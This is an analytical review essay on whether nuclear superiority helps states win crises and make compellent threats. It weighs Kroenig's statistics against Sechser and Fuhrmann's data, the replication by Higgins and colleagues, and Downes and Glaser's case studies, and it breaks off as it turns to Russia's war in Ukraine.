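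Jervis called this change the nuclear revolution. He expected it to make crises between nuclear powers rare and the status quo hard to overturn. He also expected the outcome of a crisis to depend on resolve, with the number of weapons on each side having little effect on who gave way. In terms of critical risk, he thought leaders in a superpower crisis faced losses more like 1,000 against 1,100 than 90 against 990.

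His argument does not apply to a country whose forces might not survive an attack, such as China in 1969. It also depends on the assumption that second strikes are secure, which later scholars have challenged. Preble and Ruiz describe a 2006 argument by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that modernisation had brought the United States to nuclear primacy or close to it. Brendan Green and Austin Long have also argued that retaliatory forces are more vulnerable than Jervis's followers supposed.

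Paul Nitze, who credited American strength with the Soviet retreat over Cuba, had explained how nuclear superiority could matter without anyone winning a nuclear war. In his 1956 article he compared nuclear weapons to the queens in chess. The queens might never take a piece, but their position could decide which side could safely advance "a limited-war bishop or even a cold-war pawn". Leaders look ahead to where a confrontation might end, and a side that would be worse off at every further stage of escalation has a reason to stop earlier, or not to start.

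In the 1970s Nitze feared that the advantage was passing to Moscow. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976 that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles with only part of its force. An American president would then have to choose between yielding and attacking Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviets had enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. Nitze thought that even if Moscow never launched such an attack, Soviet leaders might take greater risks elsewhere because both governments could foresee the result.

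Jervis replied that no sane Soviet leader would stake his country on an American president choosing not to retaliate. The United States would still have thousands of warheads on submarines and bombers. Nitze's argument also depends on leaders calculating the later stages of a nuclear exchange while deciding how to handle a smaller dispute. Betts found little sign that American presidents did this, and Kennedy's remarks about the missiles in Cuba suggest that he did not.

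The Soviet Union supported a Cuban intervention in Angola in 1975 and invaded Afghanistan in 1979, roughly as Nitze would have expected of a government that felt more secure. But the Vietnam War had also left Americans reluctant to fight in distant countries, and Afghanistan was on the Soviet border, so both moves had other possible explanations. The early comparative studies could not separate these explanations because they began with moves that governments had made, whereas much of Nitze's claim concerned moves that a weaker side would decide not to try.

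## Statistical tests of superiority and resolve, 2009 to 2026

Betts studied about a dozen crises closely and could not say how much the nuclear balance had contributed to their outcomes. From 2009, political scientists instead took long lists of international disputes, recorded which side had nuclear weapons and how many, and tested statistically whether the better-armed side did better. The January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* included two of these studies. One found that nuclear superiority helps a state win crises, and the other found that nuclear weapons do almost nothing to help a state coerce others.

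Most of this research relies on one of two datasets. The International Crisis Behavior project (ICB) catalogues crises and records whether each participant ended with a victory, a compromise, a stalemate or a defeat. Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset lists cases in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force to get it, and records whether the target complied.

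### Counting crises

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, compared pairs of opponents in the ICB crises of 1945 to 2000. A nuclear state was more likely to prevail when its opponent had no nuclear weapons, and such crises were shorter. Nuclear states did less well against each other. This is evidence that a nuclear monopoly has value, but not that having the larger of two arsenals does.

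These tests measured possession of nuclear weapons rather than nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser count 79 pairs of states in 36 crises with at least one nuclear-armed participant, and find that a nuclear threat backed a demand for change in only 6 percent of them. In the other 94 percent, nuclear weapons can have mattered only if Nitze was right that they affect disputes in which nobody invokes them.

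In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig examined 20 crises between 1950 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Some crises involved several countries, so he divided them into 26 pairs of opponents and entered each pair twice, once from each side, for a total of 52 observations. He counted an ICB victory as a success and everything else as a failure. The side with more warheads succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the side with fewer.

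Kroenig (2013) argues that nuclear superiority increases a state's resolve by raising its critical risk, the highest risk of nuclear war it will accept before yielding. The state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will accept more risk. He argues that this holds even when both sides have secure second-strike forces, because a war that ruins both can still be worse for one of them.

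The coercive value of superiority depends on how much worse a nuclear war would be for one side than for the other, and the advantage nearly vanishes if leaders on both sides expect ruin. Charles Glaser pressed this objection in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's 2018 book. He thought Kroenig underestimated how completely the side with fewer weapons could destroy the other side's society. Debs (2026), in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, is more favorable to the advocates of superiority, with a model in which the nuclear balance matters militarily and might offer an escape from stalemate. Even in this model, greater nuclear capabilities clearly improve a state's security only under narrow circumstances. If they make striking first more attractive, they may win the state better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

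Kroenig developed his theory after finding his result. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (Kroenig 2013), he recalls that he expected superiority not to matter, was surprised by the correlation, and spent several months looking for an explanation. This is a legitimate way to develop a theory, but the crises that led him to it cannot also serve as an independent test of it.

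His results on stakes were less stable. In a 2011 memo for the Stanton Foundation, based on 54 observations, he found no support for the idea that the side with more at stake wins. The published article, based on 52 observations, found some. The 2018 book repeats the main analysis, and its chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* reports that superior states are over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. The raw success rates from 2013 differ by a factor of about three and a half, so the larger figure presumably comes from the statistical model. With so few crises, the choice of model matters a great deal.

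### Counting threats

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) sets out two conditions for an effective compellent threat. The threatener should be able to seize what it demands, so that the target cannot keep it by refusing. Carrying out the threat should also do the threatener little harm, so that the target believes the threat.

Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. Sechser and Fuhrmann illustrate this with Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. Pakistan could not sensibly take the territory with nuclear weapons, because they would kill people it regards as kin and might leave the land uninhabitable. It could threaten New Delhi instead, but a nuclear attack made for gain would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps military intervention. A state might accept these consequences to survive, but its survival is seldom at stake when it makes a compellent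 threat, because it is usually demanding something it has lived without, often for decades.

They tested this on the full list of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book. Nuclear states succeeded in 20 percent of their threats, compared with 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons. When nuclear states had a nuclear monopoly over the target, they succeeded only 16 percent of the time.

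Many of the non-nuclear threats date from before 1945, and the gap between 20 and 32 percent nearly disappears without them. Among threats made since then, non-nuclear states succeeded in 16 of 69, or 23 percent, and nuclear states in 10 of 49, or 20 percent. These results still count against the view that nuclear weapons make threats more effective, but they give no reason to think that nuclear weapons make threats less effective.

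The American cases also show that the list is weak evidence about nuclear weapons in particular. Sechser and Fuhrmann point to failed American threats against Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990–91 and 2003, Afghanistan in 1998 and 2001, and Serbia in 1999. The United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority each time, but it also had enough conventional force to attack without nuclear weapons, and in most cases it did. Few of these governments can have taken the risk of a nuclear attack seriously when they refused.

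Sechser and Fuhrmann knew that most of the threats they studied were not nuclear. They included every compellent threat by a nuclear state to test Nitze's view that nuclear weapons always matter, and their design is reasonable for that purpose. In their 2017 book, they also examined nineteen possible cases of nuclear compellence individually. Downes and Glaser judge that only about half a dozen of these were attempts at nuclear compellence, and that most of those failed.

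### Why the two counts disagree

Kroenig counted crises, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann counted compellent threats, which not every crisis contains. In 1964 the United States flew Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. The Soviets protested, the hostages came out, and the crisis counts as an American victory over the Soviet Union. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) point out in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union and won no concession from it.

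A state can also win a crisis without getting its opponent to comply with a demand. In 1995 China held military exercises near Taiwan to discourage moves towards independence, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier. The crisis counts as an American victory because China did not attack. If American power helped prevent an attack, it did so by deterrence. Kroenig's result could therefore be correct and still be weak evidence about compellence.

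Kroenig replies that the distinction between deterrence and compellence is too fine to determine which cases to study. Even Kennedy's 1962 demand can be read as either, so Kroenig would rather examine every serious confrontation between nuclear states than exclude some because of a debatable label. This is a fair defence of studying crises, but it does not justify counting the Congo rescue as a case of coercion.

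Kroenig also criticised the threat data. He argued that a new dataset should roughly agree with established ones, and called this one's results "nothing short of bizarre". In 10 of 29 statistical models in the online appendix, nuclear weapons made a threatener significantly less likely to succeed, and conventional strength did the same in several others. He concluded that the coding must favour weak states.

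Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, whatever the results. They also argued that weak states have good reasons to resist strong ones, such as protecting their reputation, and that Kroenig's own study had found conventional power and stakes to be poor predictors too. Kroenig objected that conventional power did predict success in his wider sample of all states, and failed to do so only among nuclear states. He also pointed out that a weak state's reasons to resist don't explain why weak states should be better at making threats.

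A more likely explanation is that strong states ask for more. Suppose a strong state could safely demand half of a neighbour's province and a weak one a tenth. If both ask for somewhat more than is safe, the neighbour may refuse them equally often, but the strong state gets far more each time it succeeds. A success rate leaves out the size of the demand, so equal rates don't prove that power is useless.

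States also choose whether to make threats. Kroenig returned to Sechser's data with Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger, and they described the results in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Good Authority, 2014). They accepted that threats by nuclear and non-nuclear states had succeeded at similar rates since 1945. But nuclear states had made a threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and other states once in every 16,000. Nuclear states therefore succeeded about fourteen times as often per opportunity, once in 5,000 compared with once in 69,000.

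These opportunities must include many pairs of states with no quarrel, because the rates are so low. The early nuclear powers mostly had interests and forces all over the world, and would probably have made more threats than most states even without the bomb. The study tried to address this objection by comparing how the same countries behaved towards different opponents. Nuclear states had made 49 compellent threats against states with fewer nuclear weapons or none, and no such threats against states with more.

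Forty-two of those 49 targets had no nuclear weapons, so the evidence about superiority is limited to seven threats by the state with the larger arsenal and none by the state with the smaller one. Even the zero is doubtful, because Downes and Glaser count Khrushchev's demands over Berlin in 1958 and 1961 as nuclear compellent threats, and the American arsenal was then far larger than the Soviet one. Superiority may well encourage governments to make threats, but it is not necessary.

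### Kroenig and his critics

In 2013, Sechser and Fuhrmann also observed that the superior side had won only 10 of the 20 crises, which they compared to a coin flip. The comparison is misleading because, in their own table, eight crises had no winner and the inferior side alone won just two, the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the war in Angola. By Kroenig's count, at least one superior state succeeded in 55 percent of the crises, and at least one inferior state in 20 percent. Superior states did succeed more often, but it is unclear whether 20 crises are enough to rule out chance, or whether nuclear weapons caused the difference.

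A more serious objection is that Kroenig compared the Soviet arsenal separately with each Western one. He therefore treated the Soviet Union in 1961 as inferior to the United States but superior to Britain and France. Because the ICB counts that crisis as a Soviet victory, it produced four observations in favour of superiority, even though the side with far more nuclear weapons lost. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that the effect of superiority disappears when they add allies' arsenals together.

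Kroenig rejects crediting a state with its ally's nuclear weapons, and the Suez crisis supports his objection. The United States was Britain's ally in 1956 but was pressing it to withdraw, so Britain could hardly have relied on American bombs. He prefers to leave out states with a nuclear-armed protector, and says his main findings still hold.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also accused Kroenig of inflating his sample by entering each pair of states twice. Kroenig defended this as standard practice, since both sides in a crisis can achieve their goals, or neither. But the two entries are not independent, so he needed a statistical adjustment. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that the variable used for this adjustment was garbled. They said that his main findings held after a correction but were somewhat weaker. Kroenig replied that the error "in no way affects my results".

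### The replication

Five weeks later, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran Kroenig's analysis in *Survivability not Superiority* and found that the error affected his results. With a sample this small, results can depend heavily on a technical detail.

Ordinary statistical formulas treat every observation as a separate piece of evidence, so they understate the uncertainty if a researcher enters the same event twice. The usual remedy is to group related observations into clusters and calculate the uncertainty from those. Kroenig's 26 pairs should have formed 26 clusters, but his clustering variable identified only 17.

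The estimated effect of superiority is the same in all three rows of the table below, and only its uncertainty changes. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if superiority made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which requires an estimate at least about 1.96 times its standard error. The ratios of estimate to standard error in the table are calculated from the p-values.

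| Calculation | Clusters | Estimate divided by standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Kroenig published it | 17 | about 2.9 | 0.003 |
| With the right clusters | 26 | about 2.1 | 0.039 |
| With a stronger correction for few clusters | 26 | about 1.8 | 0.072 |

Using the right clusters makes the standard error about 43 percent larger. The result is still significant at the 5 percent level, as Sechser and Fuhrmann had said. But clustering works well only with many clusters, and with few it still understates the uncertainty. The second row includes a simple correction that multiplies the estimated variance by 26/25, which changes very little. The third row uses a method that also allows for how strongly each cluster pulls on the estimate, and it takes the result past the 5 percent threshold. (The draft's text misprints the last p-value as 0.7198, while its chart has 0.07198.)

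A p-value of 0.072 is still weak evidence for Kroenig's claim that superiority helps, since the 5 percent threshold is only a convention. But it is much weaker than the evidence he thought he had, and it depends heavily on which cases are included. When Higgins and colleagues removed one crisis at a time, using the stronger correction, the result was significant only without Angola. When they removed Britain and France, which was close to the test Kroenig said his findings had passed, the result was not significant with either correction.

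They also disputed seven of his coding decisions:

- France should not be in the data for 1961, because it had tested a bomb but had no usable weapons until 1964.
- Israel should not be there for the Six-Day War of 1967, because the CIA believed it had no nuclear weapons yet.
- The Congo rescue should go, since the United States took little part in it.
- The Sino-Soviet conflict of 1969 should be a stalemate, as it is in the ICB. Kroenig had changed it to a Soviet victory on the strength of Henry Kissinger's memoirs.
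- The Korean crisis of 1950 should be a Soviet victory, again as in the ICB.
- The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 should be a draw, because China may never have intended to invade and did discourage a declaration of independence.
- Neither India nor Pakistan should count as superior in 1999 or 2001.

Some of the revisions to Kroenig's coding are debatable. Downes and Glaser, for instance, agree with Kroenig that Soviet threats achieved something in 1969. Higgins and colleagues therefore asked how confident one would have to be in the revisions for Kroenig's result to fail. For each disputed entry, they had a computer use their coding with a set probability and otherwise keep Kroenig's. They created 200 versions of the data at each probability, analysed every version and combined the results.

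Here they used a more lenient significance threshold of 10 percent. When they considered all seven revisions, a probability of only about 5 percent was enough to make the effect of superiority insignificant. The required probability was about 20 percent if they accepted Kroenig's view of India and Pakistan, and about 50 percent if they disputed only Korea and the Sino-Soviet conflict. These low figures are less damning than they sound because the result had a p-value of 0.072 before any revision, so a small change was enough to raise it to 0.10.

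A harder problem is that the states with more nuclear weapons nearly always had stronger conventional forces too. The only exceptions are the Soviet-American observations for Angola in 1975 and Afghanistan in 1979. A statistical model can separate the effects of the two kinds of strength only by extrapolating to cases that never happened, and small changes in the model then change the answer. When Higgins and colleagues replaced Kroenig's measure of conventional strength, a state's exact share of the pair's total, with whether that share was more or less than half, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.383. Historians of the Cuban crisis face the same difficulty because the United States was ahead in both kinds of strength, and adding more crises in which one side led in both doesn't remove it.

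Higgins and colleagues found that states with a secure second strike, rather than those with nuclear superiority, tended to win. This result was significant at the 5 percent level in all but two of their models. It fits a version of Kroenig's theory in which a leader fears any nuclear attack on his cities and cares little whether it involves ten weapons or a thousand. In that version, a state that might lose its whole arsenal in a first strike has much more to fear from a crisis than a state that can certainly retaliate. But the finding comes from the same few crises, and a secure second strike may partly be a proxy for being a superpower. Higgins and colleagues call the finding tentative and advise against drawing any strong conclusions from the data.

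Kroenig had already answered this kind of criticism in general terms when he told Sechser and Fuhrmann that their standard was unrealistically high. Researchers cannot assign nuclear superiority to countries at random and should not want thousands of nuclear crises to study. He wrote that it is worth having a best answer to an important question even without a perfect one. That is reasonable, but the best available answer can still be too uncertain to guide decisions about how many weapons to build, and Kroenig's appears too uncertain for that after the replication.

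### What leaders thought the balance was

These studies measure the nuclear balance by counting warheads. In a 2022 article in *International Security*, "The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It," David Logan argued that warhead counts are a poor guide to what leaders perceive. A count can affect a crisis only if leaders know it roughly and think it is the right measure. Logan found that governments judge the balance by many features of the two forces and often have poor information about the other side's. He also found that the results of the earlier statistical studies depended on which measure of the balance he used.

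The superpowers' own misjudgements support him, and they went beyond the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* reports that American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles were frequently off by as much as 20 percent. An error of that size would not have hidden the American lead of 1962, but it could easily have led a government to misjudge which arsenal was larger once the two were close in size.

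Counting warheads also produces odd results under parity. The Soviet Union supported the winning side in Angola in 1975 and invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and the ICB counts both as Soviet victories. Because the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one between the two crises, Angola is evidence against the value of superiority and Afghanistan is evidence for it. But both superpowers had secure second strikes in both years, and the change in warhead totals probably made little difference to either crisis.

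The problem is worst for India and Pakistan. Higgins and colleagues cite estimates of effectively zero to 90 weapons for India and 24 to 90 for Pakistan. Kroenig averaged such estimates and treated India as superior. India probably had the larger stockpile, but Pakistan boasted that its weapons and command systems were better, and neither government probably knew the other's total. Yet the 1999 Kargil conflict counts as a victory for nuclear superiority, and Preble and Ruiz list it among the four crises that advocates of superiority rely on.

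South Asian Voices adds that the data stop in 2001 and so omit later clashes between India and Pakistan, which have been more frequent and arguably less restrained. Most of the evidence comes from the Cold War and may not apply to the countries now most likely to have a nuclear crisis.

These crises also may not belong in one sample. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) distinguishes four types, called the staircase, stability-instability, brinkmanship and firestorm models. Kroenig's theory is about brinkmanship. If other crises worked differently, an average over all of them may describe none of them well, which would help explain why researchers have found large effects, limited effects and no effect.

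### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser think both camps have studied the wrong events. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, their January 2024 draft, they count only demands for change that came with an open or implied nuclear threat, and find ten such threats in nine cases since 1945. By their definition, only 17 percent of Kroenig's observations include such a threat.

That rule excludes the Taiwan Strait crises, the Gulf War of 1991 and the exchanges between the United States and North Korea in 2017. It also excludes Israel in 1973 and Pakistan in 1990, when each state used nuclear signals to draw the United States into a crisis rather than to coerce its enemy.

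The table lists their verdicts next to the winners that the ICB records, as Sechser and Fuhrmann report them. An expected threat is one the target could foresee when it entered or prolonged the dispute.

| Date | Threat | Demand | Expected or surprise | Did the threat succeed? | ICB winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | US to Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Yes | Not in Kroenig's data |
| 1956 | USSR to Britain and France | Leave Suez | Surprise | No, they left for other reasons | US and USSR |
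| 1958 | USSR to US, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | Expected | No | None |
| 1961 | USSR to US, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | Expected | No | USSR |
| 1962 | US to USSR | Remove missiles from Cuba | Partly both | Yes, with gains for both sides | US |
| June 1969 | USSR to China | Resume border talks | Expected | No | None |
| August 1969 | USSR to China | Resume border talks | Expected | Yes | None (USSR in Kroenig's version) |
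| October 1969 | US to USSR and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Expected | No | Not in Kroenig's data |
| 1973 | US to Egypt | Withdraw request for foreign troops | Surprise | No, Egypt complied for other reasons | US |
| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | End support for militants and hand over twenty suspects | Expected | No | India |

The last row shows how far the two kinds of verdict can differ. After an attack on its parliament, India sent 800,000 troops to the border and moved nuclear-capable missiles. The troops then waited there for months, while Indian officials promised to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, made superficial concessions and soon went back on them. The ICB records an Indian victory, which counts as a success for superiority in Kroenig's data, while Downes and Glaser record a failed nuclear threat.

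Three of the ten threats succeeded, a rate of 30 percent, though a percentage means little with so few cases. The Japanese case also differs from the others because the United States had already used the bomb. Excluding that case, two of nine threats succeeded, and in one of those, over Cuba, the Soviet Union also won concessions. Downes and Glaser say some of the remaining cases are ambiguous, and that two of the ten, the alert of October 1969 and the note to Egypt, barely qualify as nuclear threats.

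*Security Studies* published the final version of *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) in June 2026. The abstract keeps the distinction between the two kinds of threat and the case studies of Japan and the Sino-Soviet conflict. It no longer gives a success rate, so the figures of ten threats and three successes come from the 2024 draft.

### Expected and surprise threats

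Downes and Glaser begin with six factors that should affect how convincing a nuclear threat is: the nuclear balance, the threatener's own vulnerability, how much the threatener has at stake in absolute terms, how its stakes compare with the target's, norms against using nuclear weapons, and the conventional balance. A conventional advantage should make the threat less convincing, because the target has less reason to believe that the threatener would use nuclear weapons if it could easily get what it wants with conventional forces.

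These factors should help predict when a state will make a nuclear threat, but in most crises they should not predict whether the threat works, because of the selection effect. Targets that were badly outgunned and cared little about the dispute have usually given way before the threat is made.

New information about how far each side will go decides such a case. Khrushchev's repeated postponements over Berlin suggested to the Americans that he was bluffing. Soviet signals in August 1969 alarmed China, although those in June had not.

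A surprise threat is different because the target left nuclear weapons out of its earlier decisions. It may not have known that the weapons existed, as in Japan, or may have thought them irrelevant to the dispute. The threat makes the target consider the nuclear balance for the first time, so a large advantage should help the threatener. If the arsenals are similar, or the threatener's is smaller, a surprise threat can still work by revealing that the threatener cares more about the dispute than the target had realised.

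A nuclear confrontation can come as a partial surprise. A government may enter a dispute believing the chance of one is small, and so give the other side's arsenal little weight. If the confrontation comes, that weight was too low, and the nuclear balance can still affect what the government does next.

By this reasoning, if most targets foresaw the danger, a study of compellent threats could find no advantage for nuclear states even if their arsenals had mattered a great deal at an earlier stage. Sechser and Fuhrmann's result is then weaker evidence against nuclear coercion than it seems. Kroenig's result is also open to doubt, since the theory predicts little connection between arsenals and outcomes in crises that both sides entered knowing the risks. Both studies included tests for selection, but Downes and Glaser argue that earlier work on nuclear compellence had not dealt with the problem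 adequately. They name one recent exception, Fanlo and Sukin, who argued in 2023 that the side with the smaller arsenal in a nuclear crisis is usually more resolved.

Downes and Glaser's theory has little evidence behind it so far. It predicts that expected threats will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, which almost any record would satisfy, and they concede that only one case, the Sino-Soviet conflict, escalated through a long series of steps. Surprise threats succeeded in two of four cases, counting Cuba. The Suez failure fits the theory because the Soviet Union had little at stake and could barely reach its targets. The failure of the American note to Egypt fits less well because Egypt had no nuclear weapons, so Downes and Glaser have to attribute it to the threat being vague and remote.

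Their two surprise successes are also open to dispute. Japan's cabinet expected more atomic bombs but stayed divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. By then the Soviet Union had also entered the war against Japan, three days after Hiroshima. Downes and Glaser think that the bombs played at least a significant part, and that it may be impossible to say whether the bombs or the Soviet entry mattered more.

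Cuba is a surprise only if Khrushchev expected to finish installing the missiles before the Americans found them. Downes and Glaser believe he did, although Kennedy's public warning in September had given him some reason to expect trouble. They list the move to DEFCON 2 as the nuclear threat, but they say news of it reached Moscow too late to affect his decision to withdraw. In their account, he decided on 25 October because he feared that an invasion of Cuba would lead to nuclear war, and the alert at most persuaded him to ask for less in return. If so, the general danger of escalation did more to persuade him to withdraw than the specific threat did, and a list of nuclear threats may omit part of what makes nuclear weapons coercive.

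Such a list also cannot include a target that gave way before anyone threatened it. Downes and Glaser accept that this could happen, but they think any concession worth making in advance would be large enough to notice, and they know of no examples.

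## Concessions made before any threat, and the war in Ukraine

If weaker states often give way to a dominant nuclear power before anyone threatens them, the crises on record make that power look much less successful than it is. Suppose a state with a far larger arsenal has 100 disputes with weaker opponents. In 70 of them, the weaker side recognizes the imbalance and concedes without being threatened. The other 30 become crises, and each side wins 15. The stronger side prevails in 85 of the 100 disputes, but a researcher who studies only the crises finds that it won half of them and concludes that its arsenal made no difference.

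The same 30 crises are also consistent with the opposite pattern, in which the stronger side dropped 70 demands because it thought no gain was worth even a small risk of nuclear war.

| The 70 disputes that never became crises (all figures invented) | Crises the stronger side won, out of 30 | Disputes in which it got its way, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker side yielded in all 70 | 15 | 85 |
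| Each side yielded in 35 | 15 | 50 |
| The stronger side yielded in all 70 | 15 | 15 |

Researchers can tell these three histories apart only by examining what governments did when there was no crisis, not by studying crises more carefully.

### Why the weakest states stand firm

In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin (2023) expect a vastly weaker state to accept its opponent's demands before a crisis begins, because it risks annihilation in a nuclear war, unless accepting them would also threaten its existence. In their theory, the weak states that do enter crises are therefore desperate, and will raise the risk of war further than a strong opponent with less at stake.

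Sukin's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) describes how Fanlo and Sukin tested this. Earlier researchers had usually called a state superior if it had even one more warhead than its opponent. Fanlo and Sukin instead tried every possible cut-off for the ratio between the two arsenals. At a cut-off of seven, for example, they compared only opponents whose arsenals differed by a factor of seven or more. They took their crises from the ICB data, which by then ran to 2010.

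With the old definition, they again found that the side with more weapons was significantly more likely to win. The advantage disappeared once they required a lead of two to one. At eighteen to one, roughly the American lead over China in 2023, the weaker side held off its opponent 82 percent of the time. At fifty to one, the side with the larger arsenal always failed.

The highest cut-offs leave very few crises, so "always" means less than it seems to. The Cuban crisis, which Sukin puts at about eight to one, is excluded well before the cut-off reaches eighteen. Crises that neither side won also count as failures. The Berlin crisis of 1961 is arguably an exception to the rule if France counts as a nuclear power, because the ICB records a Soviet victory.

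Sukin concludes that a larger American arsenal would probably not help against small nuclear powers such as North Korea and might backfire. This goes further than the evidence allows, because the data cover only crises and, by her own theory, a dominant state makes its gains before a crisis starts. In the invented example, the stronger side would still have got its way in 70 of 100 disputes if it had lost all 30 crises.

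*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh, 2023) comes closer to providing the missing evidence. If a larger arsenal makes opponents more cautious, they should start fewer crises against the state that has it. Using new data on the strategic balance, Suh found no such reduction, and the result held across several measures of the balance. Khrushchev over Berlin and Mao on Zhenbao both started confrontations when their nuclear arsenals were far smaller than their opponents'.

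This counts against the idea that inferior nuclear powers quietly give way. But Suh studied only pairs of nuclear-armed states, and quiet concessions seem most likely when one side has no nuclear weapons. A state can also start a crisis over one issue while giving way on several others.

### What states gain by getting the bomb

Anderson, Debs and Monteiro (2019), in *General Nuclear Compellence*, look for concessions outside crises. They define general compellence as a new nuclear state's ability to get better treatment from allies and adversaries by having an arsenal. The state need not threaten anyone or even intend the effect. Other governments see that a future conflict could turn nuclear, and they change their policies to make such a conflict less likely.

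They expect a state with weak conventional forces and little support from its allies to gain the most, because it is the most likely to be driven to use the bomb. They expect a strong state to gain little. They illustrate the argument with four countries.

South Africa finished its first nuclear device in 1979, when it already outspent its main adversary, Angola, about five to one. Its leaders hoped to use the bomb to get American help. "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running," P. W. Botha later explained. The help never came, and in 1986 Congress imposed sanctions on the apartheid government over President Reagan's veto.

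France already had strong American protection when it tested its bomb in 1960. According to Anderson and colleagues, the bomb gave it independence. France withdrew from NATO's command structure and made the alliance remove its bases from French soil, and the United States tolerated both.

Israel gained much more. American arms sales to it averaged about $80 million a year from 1960 to 1967 and $1.1 billion a year from 1969 to 1973. Washington agreed to meet Israel's needs for conventional weapons in return for Israel keeping its nuclear arsenal secret. The sales also grew for other reasons, but William Quandt, a former National Security Council official, wrote in 1991 that American policymakers had long wanted to keep Israel from relying on nuclear deterrence alone, though they "rarely mentioned" this view in their deliberations. If he was right, historians who consider only the reasons policymakers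 wrote down will miss some nuclear leverage.

China is the most important of the four cases because it involves a concession to an adversary. Until China's first nuclear test in 1964, American officials refused to improve relations at Taiwan's expense. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger told Zhou Enlai that two-thirds of the American forces on Taiwan would leave soon after the Vietnam War ended, and that Washington no longer advocated two Chinas. In an article a few years earlier, Richard Nixon had warned of a nuclear confrontation with China. On his way to Beijing in February 1972, he listed what each side wanted and included "Reduce danger of confrontation and conflict" among their shared aims.

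Downes and Glaser object that three of the four countries won their concessions from allies, and that the United States had other reasons to court China, above all to isolate the Soviet Union. They find no direct evidence that China's bomb affected the decision. They dismiss the other cases a little too quickly, since Anderson and colleagues also report that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, hinted to Israeli ministers that Israel's weapons had influenced his decision to make peace. But the evidence for this comes largely from the Israeli side, and Sadat had many other motives.

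Nixon's notes are the closest thing here to the evidence needed to show a silent concession, because he made the concession himself and wrote the notes at the time. But they are inconclusive, since he wrote of confrontation in general, without mentioning nuclear weapons, and also listed restraint on the Soviet Union. If China's bomb did influence him, a country with tens of thousands of warheads conceded to one with a handful, which would be an example of the stronger side yielding, as in the last row of the table.

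### Would anyone notice a silent concession?

Downes and Glaser expect any silent concession to be large enough to notice. They reason from the norm against using nuclear weapons, which scholars call the nuclear taboo. If a government accepts this norm, its opponents won't expect it to make nuclear threats over minor or middling issues, so they would concede in advance only over something very valuable.

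They also think a target has good reason to wait. The threat may never come, in which case the target has given up nothing. If it does come, the target can usually still give in before any attack. They allow an exception for a severe crisis or a conventional war, which might turn nuclear against the wishes of both sides, but such a crisis or war would already be in the historical record.

This is a strong reply to the idea of a single large concession, because historians would know if Stalin had given up Romania in 1945. It would be harder to establish why he had done so. The United States changed its position on Taiwan publicly, and scholars still disagree about whether China's bomb had anything to do with it.

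The reply is weaker for small, repeated concessions. A government might refuse to host a foreign base, cancel an exercise and soften a vote at the United Nations, and no historian would count any of these as a victory for nuclear weapons. In Avey's account, Stalin did something similar by keeping his disputes with the Americans small. Downes and Glaser could answer that nobody expects a nuclear threat over a vote. But a small dispute can escalate, and even a very small risk of war can outweigh a very small prize. If the stronger side would lose 90 in a war and the weaker side 990, as in the earlier invented figures, and the dispute is worth only 1 to each, their critical risks are about 1.1% and 0.1%. The weaker side would therefore yield rather than accept a risk of war above about one in a thousand.

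This does not show that such concessions are common, or that nuclear weapons cause them. A large army and a large economy also give neighbours a reason to make concessions. When one state has the strongest army, economy and nuclear arsenal, it is nearly impossible to trace its rivals' small concessions to the arsenal in particular.

A government that concedes before any threat can present the change as its own idea and avoid the humiliation of retreating in public.

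Finally, a state may take what it wants with conventional forces and use its nuclear weapons only to keep others from interfering. It makes no demand of its victim backed by a nuclear threat, and its warnings to outsiders count as deterrence, so such cases do not appear in lists of compellent threats. Yet the state might not have dared to attack without its nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser accept a version of this point, noting that a new nuclear state might become more willing to use its conventional forces.

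*Threading the Needle* suggests that opportunities of this kind should be rare between nuclear rivals, partly because the target can arrange its nuclear forces to make even a limited attack dangerous. A target without nuclear weapons cannot do that.

### Russia's monopoly over Ukraine

Ukraine had no nuclear weapons when Russia invaded it in February 2022. In *For as Long as It Works*, Idarand (2025) calls the war an unprecedented case of large-scale conventional aggression shielded with nuclear threats.

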